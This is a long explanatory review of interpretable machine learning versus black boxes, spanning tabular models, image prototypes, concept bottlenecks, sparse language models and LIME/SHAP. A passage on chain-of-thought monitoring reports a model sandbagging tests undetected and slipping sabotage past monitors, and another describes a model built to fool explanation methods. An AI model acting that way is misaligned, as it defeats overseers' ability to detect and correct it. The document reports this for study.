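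Suppose there are 7,000 records and λ is 0.005, the value used for CORELS on the ProPublica data. An extra leaf is worth its penalty only if it corrects at least 35 mistakes. Splitting a leaf with only 20 mistakes therefore can't be worthwhile, so the algorithm can discard every larger tree that splits it. For each partly built tree, the algorithm also calculates the lowest total that any completed version could reach, including mistakes that no tree could avoid because two people with identical inputs had different outcomes. If the best tree found so far already matches or beats that total, the algorithm discards the partial tree and every tree that could be built from it. When no trees remain to check, the best tree found is optimal.

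The proof covers only the training records and the yes-or-no inputs given to GOSDT. Somebody first has to convert age into questions such as "under 21?", and each additional cut-off makes the search longer. Even the best tree with nine leaves can give at most nine different risks, so it ties many pairs of people whom an additive model could rank. Small trees do best when a few sharp distinctions matter and worst when many inputs each matter a little.

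### Comparisons with black boxes

Results from a single data set can mislead in either direction, so broader studies are more useful. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. The comparison included black boxes, so it does test the trade-off claim. They tuned all the models extensively, which took 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data, and that it is a misconception that only black boxes can be highly accurate. This contradicts the idea that interpretable models are always less accurate, but they could still be slightly less accurate on average.

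*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found that the EBM trailed the best black box by 0.0014 in average AUC on 24 real data sets. The averages were 0.9094 for LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, 0.9080 for the EBM, and 0.9079 for XGBoost, another form. With 16 synthetic data sets included, the EBM had the best average rank of the six models. The study's own, more compact model, tested in two versions, trailed the EBM and the boosted trees by 0.006 to 0.014 on average. The larger loss therefore came from making the model more compact, which fits Rudin and her co-authors' distinction between sparsity and interpretability.

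In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed published comparisons of the two kinds of model on real tabular data. They found no consistent winner on the most commonly reported measures. Neural networks tended to do better on data sets that were larger or had more inputs, although this advantage had shrunk over time, and additive models remained competitive on smaller ones. Many of the reviewed papers did not report the size of their data sets or networks, which limits how well the differences can be explained.

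Additive models can also be more accurate than less interpretable ones. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), an EBM with pairwise interaction terms predicted claim size slightly better than XGBoost and several neural and statistical models.

### A ranking without black boxes

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of interpretable models, shows which of them does best but not how much accuracy people give up by using one, because it includes no tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks for comparison. It tested nine methods for predicting a quantity (regression) on 137 real data sets and seven for predicting a yes-or-no outcome (classification) on another 79, with four methods used for both tasks. The methods range from linear models and single trees to EBMs, GOSDT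 and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data.

In regression, the ranking was stable, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top, and Billa and colleagues could predict fairly well from a data set's characteristics which method would perform best. In classification, they found no stable ranking, and the same characteristics did not usefully predict the best method. A team with a yes-or-no problem, such as most loan and bail decisions, therefore has to try several interpretable models on its own data.

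They also found that methods which explicitly search for sparse models took much longer to train, and they call this an "interpretability tax". A few extra hours probably don't matter much to a lender that trains a model once a quarter, but they matter more during development, when a team wants to read a model, fix something and train again.

### Networks that have seen millions of tables

Since 2022, a new kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, has raised the best accuracy on tabular data. It is a neural network that its developers train in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. A lender gives the network its past records, with outcomes, and a new application. The network then estimates the applicant's risk without any training on the lender's data.

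*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make the artificial tables. A program draws a random network of causes and effects, computes each node as a random function of its causes, and picks some nodes as the visible columns and one as the outcome. It discards tables whose outcome can't be predicted. TabICLv2, a leading open model, trains on 32 million tables in its first stage (500,000 steps of 64 tables each). This trains the model on the general task of working out, from labelled examples, how columns relate to an outcome.

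Foundation models took the lead only recently. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 51 data sets, selected by hand from 1,053. In its first results, foundation models were clearly ahead only on small data sets, and two of the three tested couldn't handle the largest ones. (Two of the benchmark's authors also helped build one of the foundation models.) TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss.

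By October 2026, foundation models led across the whole benchmark. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports 1,850 points for the foundation model EXAONE-Tabular with default settings, 1,452 for tuned CatBoost (the best boosted-tree model there), and 997 for a tuned linear model. So the foundation model beats boosted trees about as often as boosted trees beat a linear model. In *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, mindfulmodeler reports that foundation models won about 83 percent of the time on a separate benchmark of classification data sets.

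Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a method that is always ahead by a hair gets an excellent rating. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, report the accuracies themselves for four collections of classification data sets:

| Collection | Data sets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
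| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

If every data set counts equally, the EBM is about 3.5 percentage points behind the foundation model. CatBoost is about 2.4 points behind, so the EBM trails the kind of black box that most businesses have been using by only about 1.1 points, or a third of its gap to the foundation model. That larger gap is still the largest in this section, and anyone who says that interpretable models lose nothing on tabular data now has to account for it.

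The conditions favoured the foundation model because Eisenberg and colleagues limited every training set to 1,600 rows, and foundation models have always been strongest on small data. A large bank has far more records, so the accuracy gap there could be smaller. But 1,600 patients would be a lot for a hospital treating a rare disease.

The EBM does worse on regression. On 119 data sets, Eisenberg and colleagues measured the typical error as a share of how much the outcome varies. It was 0.479 for the foundation model TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for the EBM, so the EBM's errors were about 12 percent larger than CatBoost's and 25 percent larger than TabICLv2's. Billa and colleagues ranked EBMs near the top for regression, which is consistent with these results because the best interpretable model may still be well behind the best black box.

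### Attempts to make the networks readable

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes a method that aims to make a neural network's predictions readable while keeping its accuracy. After training an ordinary neural network, the researchers train a second one, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first one's internal activity as a longer list of features, only some of which are active for any given case. Another algorithm then looks for a short rule that describes the cases in which each feature is strongly active, such as being unmarried, under 38 and without much education. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the features.

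They measured macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each possible outcome and averages the results, so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones:

| Data set | XGBoost | XNNTab | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Active features per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.815 | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.782 | 28.7 |
| Customer churn | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.601 | 33 |
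| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.701 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 3.3 |
| Forest cover | 0.942 | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.476 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.448 | 0.224 | 32 |
| Cars | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.358 | 27 |

XNNTab is close to XGBoost on most of these datasets but clearly worse on forest cover. Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable, which seems too generous. A refused credit applicant would have to read about 19 rules, and plain logistic regression did just as well on those data. The rules are also approximate. On the income data, the listed rules describe between 24 and 82 percent of the cases that strongly activate the corresponding feature, and a feature still affects the prediction even if the algorithm finds no rule for it. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rule-finding step is post-hoc and incomplete. They did not test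 an EBM, which would have been the natural comparison.

Eisenberg and colleagues' method, TICL³, uses a foundation model to build a linear formula that makes the prediction. It first fits a single linear model, shared by all applicants, to the foundation model's outputs. For each new applicant, it then finds the 400 past cases that the foundation model represents most similarly and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. Adding the two gives a formula for that applicant, with a weight for every input. Across the four collections, TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it was more accurate than CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

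The formula describes the last step exactly, but it doesn't explain why the method chose those 400 cases or arrived at those weights, both of which depend on the foundation model. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that an input with a weight of zero may still have affected the result through the choice of cases. The formula's accuracy also depends heavily on its personal part. On ten of the data sets, the shared model alone was 76.1 percent accurate, and adding the personal correction raised this to 89.9 percent. So the shared model, which someone could check once for everybody, is not very accurate without a correction that differs for each person. An applicant might still get a useful letter from the formula, but a doctor looking for something like the asthma error would have no single set of curves to inspect.

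### How to read a small gap

Averages over many data sets hide a lot of variation, and a hospital or a lender has only one data set. The EBM matched CatBoost on BeyondArena and was two points behind on TALENT. Its results on TALENT varied more across data sets than CatBoost's did, which suggests that it did very badly on a few. For someone choosing a model, the average loss of accuracy matters less than whether their data set is one of those few, which they can find out by training both models on it.

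Tuning and combining models can also change the ranking. Erickson and colleagues found that each of the top three methods in their first ranking beat the fourth, CatBoost, only by combining the predictions of several tuned versions of itself. Readable trees can't use this reliable way of gaining accuracy, because the average of several small trees is a forest, which is hard to read. Additive scores can, because their average is another additive score, with averaged curves. Billa and colleagues add that researchers usually run comparisons when they have a new method to present, which can unintentionally bias the results in its favour. This concern applies to the results for XNNTab, TICL³ and most of the foundation models.

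Many tables of results understate the role of chance. CORELS and COMPAS differed in accuracy by half a point, while the standard deviation across test sets was almost two points. In a test set of 700 people, half a point is three or four people. For a model that is 85 percent accurate, reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 5,000 test cases, although comparing two models on the same cases takes fewer. A gap that isn't statistically significant can still be real. One of the compact models in *Complexity-Budgeted* had an average AUC 0.012 below XGBoost's and did worse on 23 of 40 data sets. The difference wasn't significant, but a real loss of about that size remains quite possible.

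Whether 0.01 of AUC is a lot depends on how people use the model. The AUC is an average over every possible cut-off:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(u)\, du$$

Here *u* is the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags, and TPR(*u*) is the share of positive cases it correctly flags at the same cut-off. If 1,100 of 10,000 pneumonia patients will die without extra care, a gain of 0.01 in AUC means that the model flags 11 more of those 1,100, averaged over all values of *u*. The number can be higher, lower or zero at a particular cut-off. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the hospital accepts flagging 20 percent of the patients who would survive without extra care, raising the AUC from 0.85 to 0.86 means flagging about 829 of the 1,100 instead of 807. How many of those 22 people live depends on whether the extra care works.

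Under the same assumptions, a rise from 0.80 to 0.81 would let a lender with 100,000 applicants, 5,000 of whom would default, avoid about 95 more defaults. The lender could instead keep the number of defaults the same and accept about 1,300 more applicants who would repay. A gap of 0.01 can therefore matter in practice. But the calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the people the model will be used on and that the recorded outcomes are the right ones to predict. The asthma error in the pneumonia project shows how the second assumption can fail.

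## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on images and language?

Networks that classify photographs of birds by their resemblance to stored examples came within 3.5 percentage points of ordinary networks' accuracy, and some were more accurate. The penalty is much larger for language, where OpenAI's most interpretable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. In both cases, people can understand only part of what the model does.

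### Pixels and word fragments

"High debt" means the same thing on every loan application, but the top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a wing in the next. A reader would learn nothing from an additive model's curve for that pixel. Text has a similar problem, because language models split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a token's meaning depends on the tokens around it.

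An interpretable model therefore has to build meaningful parts, such as beaks or topics, before it can use them to make a prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* acknowledges that neural networks outperform other methods on such raw data. Designers usually keep a neural network to find the parts and try to make the later steps interpretable. Rudin and her co-authors say that many such designs gain substantial interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the hardest image benchmarks.

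### Birds that look like other birds

One of the designs they cite is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested on 200 species of bird. An ordinary image network first turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of at least 128 numbers describing one region. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular sparrow. The model calculates the distance *d* between a prototype and every cell, and keeps the best match:

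$$\text{similarity} = \max_{\text{cells}} \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the result finite. A perfect match gets the highest possible score, and a very distant patch gets about zero. The model then adds up the weighted similarity scores for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and the wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. A user can compare each pair of patches side by side.

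The training algorithm first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a region close to a prototype of its own species and far from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of that species, so that people can view the prototype as an image. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it isn't a sparrow".

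Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six ordinary networks and compared each version with the original:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The average loss is about 0.8 points, but this includes gains on the two VGG networks, which were the weakest to begin with. The gap between the best results in each column is 2.1 points, which is the more relevant comparison for someone who wants the most accurate model.

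On photographs cropped around the bird, adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, close to the best ordinary networks. But developers can combine ordinary networks too, and the three ProtoPNets together have up to 6,000 prototypes. On whole photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8 percent, while the best network in the comparison, which highlights parts of the bird but has no prototypes, reached 86.5 percent.

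It is also unclear how much the prototypes explain. ProtoPNet compares image patches as lists of numbers, so two wings may match because of their colour, their shape or something a viewer wouldn't notice. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method that explains ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. If people need that method to understand the prototypes, ProtoPNet is only partly interpretable.

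In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness of such models, which is that their prototypes usually repeat the same concepts. A species' ten prototypes might include several views of the same head. To fix this, they group features from large pretrained image models into distinct parts of the bird. They also propose scores for how distinctive and how comprehensive the explanations are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

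### Named concepts and hidden signals

A prototype has no name, so the user has to work out what it represents. The design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses named concepts instead. One part of the model predicts the concepts from the image, and another predicts the label from the concepts alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. If the model predicts bone spurs where a doctor sees none, the doctor can correct that concept and get a new label.

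Developers can train the two parts independently, using the true concepts to train the second part. They can also train them in sequence, so that the second part learns from the first part's predictions, or jointly, with a setting that controls how much concept errors count. All three versions had error rates comparable to those of ordinary networks. But an ordinary network did better when it also learned to predict the concepts as a side task. That seems the fairer comparison, because both models learn from the same concept labels. The ordinary network's drawback is that correcting a concept doesn't change its prediction.

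The main criticism of these models is that a concept score can carry information about something else, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a patient needs surgery only if the knee has both bone spurs and excess fluid, but the model's only named concept is bone spurs. A jointly trained model could give a spur score of 0.9 to patients with both problems, 0.7 to those with spurs alone and 0.1 to everyone else. If scores above 0.5 count as "spurs present" and the model recommends surgery only above 0.8, it is right about both spurs and surgery every time, because the spur score also shows which patients with spurs have excess fluid.

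The explanation mentions only bone spurs, but the recommendation also depends on fluid. A doctor who confirms that a patient has spurs and raises the score from 0.7 to 1 would cause the model to recommend unnecessary surgery. Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the hidden signal, but the model could then be right for at most 75 percent of patients. So a concept model can match an ordinary network's accuracy partly because its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites at least four works with "leakage" in their titles.

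Concept models are also hard to train and evaluate because very few real data sets have concept labels, according to Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring What Matters*. They built artificial data sets in which researchers can vary the choice of concepts and the quality of the labels. Researchers can use these to tell whether a failure comes from the model's design or from the data, but not to measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose on real scans.

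### Language models with most connections removed

OpenAI has measured the trade-off more directly for language. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and most units seem to do many unrelated jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They started with all the weights, then kept only the largest in each part of the network after each training step, gradually keeping fewer. The sparsest models had about one weight in 1,000 left.

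To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm looks for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can reach a loss of 0.15 when every other unit is frozen at its average activity. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86 percent. The researchers count the connections in each circuit and average the counts over the tasks, so a lower number means a more interpretable model.

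The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it is single or double. A later step copies the type to the end of the string. Freezing just the units in this circuit makes the model much worse at the task.

Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more weights set to zero had smaller circuits and made worse predictions. Gao and colleagues thus measured the trade-off that DARPA had assumed in its chart. But they also found that larger models had a better trade-off. When they enlarged a model and kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, both its predictions and its interpretability improved.

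In another comparison, a sparse model predicted code about as well as an ordinary one, with circuits about 16 times smaller. A model can therefore be easier to read without being less accurate, if the developer can pay for enough computing. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use, so a developer with a fixed budget would end up with a much weaker model.

Reading a circuit can reveal errors that ordinary tests might miss. One model's task is to close a list with either one bracket or two. Its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

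Such readings are still slow and partial. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen circuits that looked simple. The researchers also have trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of what even these small models compute remain uninterpreted. But a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

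### Steerling-8B

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company Guide Labs announced a much larger model, a language model with eight billion parameters that can trace each token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to training data. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Just before Steerling chooses a token, a concept layer splits its internal state into three parts, and the score for each possible token is an exact sum:

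$$\text{score} = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

The developers supplied more than 33,000 named concepts. Training produces about three times as many unnamed ones, and the remainder is whatever neither kind captures. On the developers' measure, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6 percent of the scores. The developers could have raised that figure to 100 percent by leaving out the remainder, but the model was considerably less capable without it, so they did face a trade-off.

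Madsen and colleagues nevertheless argue that interpretability reduces performance only slightly and that the loss doesn't grow with scale. They trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, varying the amount of computing a thousandfold, and found what they describe as a small, fixed difference in how performance improves. These experiments are hard to extrapolate from because the concept layer makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4 percent in Steerling.

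Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on the score, because Steerling also had less training and learned by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next one.

Some of its weaknesses had little to do with interpretability. After the main training run, it scored 29.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 percent. The developers concluded they had hidden too many words in the later part of training. A short extra run with fewer hidden words and a better mix of texts raised the score to 41.6 percent.

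The sum explains only the last step, because an opaque network still determines how active each concept is. The concepts' names may also not fit. The developers had another language model rate how well the names matched the words the concepts promote, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. When they tried to steer the model by strengthening chosen concepts, roughly a third of the less common ones never became active at any strength, so they added training meant to fix this.

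There is little independent evidence. A forum comment on *Steerling-8B* suggested that the model may only appear interpretable and that its named concepts may not drive its decisions. The concepts do feed into the score, which partly addresses this concern, but the design doesn't guarantee that their names describe what they do.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling to study answers to questions such as what to do about a headache and tiredness. Adding action-oriented examples to the prompt made the answers more overconfident. The concepts that changed most were mainly general ones about procedures and reasoning, not medical ones, so the explanation wouldn't help a doctor much. The study doesn't check whether Steerling's explanations are correct, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the accuracy comparisons.

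### Reasoning that the model writes itself

Many current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is closer to the real computation than a justification written afterwards, because the model uses the text when it produces the answer. But it can leave out factors that affected the answer. If a lender's model rejects an applicant partly because of a foreign-sounding name, its chain of thought might mention only the applicant's debt.

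Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Faithfulness is still an open problem. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines whether adjusting a model's internal activity can make its reasoning more faithful. It tests several types of hint on fairly small models.

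Most of the evidence on the most capable models comes from their developers. In November 2025 OpenAI said that written reasoning seemed informative about behaviour such as deception, but that relying on it fully was "a brittle strategy" that might stop working. Several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper that called written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

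Less than a year later, the problem appeared in OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

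These findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide something. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in a secret code, and says Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Astra differs from Sol in many ways besides ability, so the comparison doesn't show that greater ability made the reasoning less readable.

OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor reasoning a core research goal. It now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' versions of Astra use tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". That compute is used to read the reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't estimate in the overview how much ability it would have to give up to keep the reasoning readable.

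A monitor that catches most sabotage can be useful even if the model's stated reasoning is incomplete. A refused loan applicant needs a fuller explanation, because the missing part may be the reason for the refusal. So it seems sensible that the Dutch regulator's draft guidance doesn't accept a language model's account of itself as an explanation.

### From birds to medical scans

Chen and colleagues compare their method to how radiologists judge a suspected tumour by its resemblance to typical ones, but they tested it on images of birds and cars. A hospital can't assume that the method would also lose at most 3.5 points of accuracy on its scans.

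Medical results can also be hard to interpret. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses nine data sets, including one on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. One of its comparisons averages accuracy over all the concepts and the diagnosis, which is what a hospital would care about most. According to the paper, this averaging makes the differences between models look smaller.

Prototypes could be especially useful in hospitals, because image networks can learn the wrong cue. If most of the sick patients came from one hospital, a network might learn to recognize that hospital's label in the corner of the x-ray. Prototypes that match images from several classes are usually pieces of background, and ProtoPNet can remove them automatically. It would probably keep the label, because the label goes with one diagnosis, but a radiologist who saw it among the prototypes could spot the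 mistake. As with the asthma rule, tests on held-back cases from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake.

### A real cost or too little effort?

Choosing an interpretable model for images or language today usually means accepting some loss of accuracy or using much more computing. Defenders of interpretable models can reply that developers have put far more work into black boxes. Chen and colleagues thought that more extensive training might narrow their model's accuracy gap, and Steerling scored lower because of a training schedule that its developers later corrected. Gao and colleagues see considerable room to train sparse models more efficiently, for instance by reactivating the many units that become inactive during training.

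Lack of effort is a plausible explanation for the accuracy gap on images, because the measured losses are small and vary with the underlying network. It is still unclear whether people understand the prototypes and concepts, and making them easier to understand could reduce accuracy, as it does in the leakage example.

More effort seems less likely to close the gap for language. Gao and colleagues expect that networks with scattered zero weights will never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, because of fundamental constraints. That limit applies to their design, so another might avoid it. They also consider the more pessimistic possibility that capable language models do complex tasks in ways no simple description can capture.

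## Can explaining a black box afterwards replace an interpretable model?

Many surveys propose keeping the most accurate model, even if it is a black box, and adding a post-hoc explanation. Breiman gave much the same advice in 2001. Adding an explanation doesn't change the model, so its accuracy stays the same. But the proposal works only if the explanation matches what the model computes and people can use it. The evidence that explanations match the model is mixed, and the evidence that they improve people's decisions is weaker.

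### How LIME explains one refusal

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. To explain a refusal, the program makes many altered copies of the application and runs the black box on each one. It then fits a linear model to the results, and copies that are closer to the original count for more:

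$$\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the black box, *g* is the linear model, π(*z*) is the weight of copy *z*, and Ω(*g*) penalizes complicated explanations. The weights that *g* gives to the inputs are the explanation.

The invented lender's network gives the applicant with high debt and a short job history a risk of 0.50. This example assumes that only those two inputs matter and leaves out the penalty. If a copy with one input changed counts a quarter as much as the original, and a copy with both changed counts a sixteenth, the best linear model gives each problem a weight of 0.26. If all the copies count equally, each weight is 0.20. As the distant copies count for less, the weights approach 0.30, the amount her risk would actually fall if she cleared her debt.

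So the explanation depends on a setting that somebody has to choose. The linear model is also useful only near this applicant. With the quarter weighting, it gives someone with neither problem a risk slightly below zero.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used them in an explanation method called SHAP, which treats the model's inputs as the group's members.

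Start with an applicant who has neither problem and a risk of 0.10, then add the problems one at a time. What each one adds depends on the order:

| Order | High debt adds | Short job history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Job history first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so each problem gets 0.20 of the rise from 0.10 to 0.50. For *n* inputs, the value of input *j* is

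$$\Phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *j*.

Subtracting the debt's 0.20 would again suggest a risk of 0.30 without the debt, when the model gives 0.20.

The error can be worse in practice. SHAP programs usually start from the average prediction, which is 0.17 for the lender's 1,000 test applicants, and fill in unknown inputs with other applicants' values. Each problem then gets a score of 0.165. An applicant who subtracts that from 0.50 expects a risk of 0.335, still above the lender's limit of 0.30, so she may see no point in paying off her debt. If she pays it off anyway, she gets the loan. In her new explanation, her job history scores 0.09 instead of 0.165, although it hasn't changed.

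These scores are correct by their own definition, because they add up to the prediction, but it is a mistake to read them as the effects of changing an input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reading is safe only for additive models, where an input's SHAP value depends on that input alone. In one example, a model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP values for age rise with age among patients similar to the one being assessed. A doctor would conclude that the model gives older patients a higher risk, but this patient's predicted risk falls as age increases, because changing the age also changes the other inputs' scores. SHAP is therefore easiest to read correctly for models that people can already understand without it.

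### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't have perfect fidelity to a black box, because if it did, it would equal the black box and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the person reading it can't tell whether their case is one of those.

This holds for explanations that stand in for the whole model, which is how Rudin uses the word, but not for every true statement about a single decision. For example, the lender can rerun its network without the high debt and truthfully tell the applicant that her risk would have been 0.20. This counterfactual explanation is simpler than the network and involves no approximation, but it is incomplete because it doesn't show what her risk would be if her income changed as well.

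An explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is the analysis in which ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A rule such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce many of the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

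Some explanations contain too little information about a model's reasons to be right or wrong. Rudin gives the example of heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that a network relied on. For a photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

### Disagreement and randomized networks

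Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. For the refused applicant, high debt scores 0.26 with one version of LIME, and 0.20 or 0.165 with Shapley values, depending on the starting point. The applicant's two problems always get equal scores in this small example, but with more inputs the methods can also disagree about which one matters most. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that the methods often disagreed. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods and used rules of thumb.

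If one explanation method lists a loan applicant's neighbourhood as the main reason for a decision and another lists her debt, the lender can send her whichever explanation is more convenient. The disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, since they measure different things.

A dishonest developer can go further and design a model to mislead these methods. LIME and SHAP both rely on altered copies of a case, many of which don't resemble real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by building a model that predicted from race alone when a case looked real, and from a harmless input when it looked like an altered copy. The explanations then tended to point to the harmless input.

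Heat maps can fail even when no one is being dishonest. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Some kinds of map did, but others, including one called guided backpropagation, barely changed even after the researchers had randomized the later layers. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which they can do for almost any network, and they look convincing because people also look at edges.

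The result shows that particular kinds of heat map are unreliable, but not that all post-hoc methods are. Passing the test doesn't prove that a map is reliable, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still mislead people about them.

### Why complex models are harder to explain

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether better algorithms could solve these problems. Many possible models would give the same output for one applicant, and an explanation of that output should rule some of them out. The researchers call an explanation informative if the remaining models form a less complex set, meaning one that is less able to fit random data.

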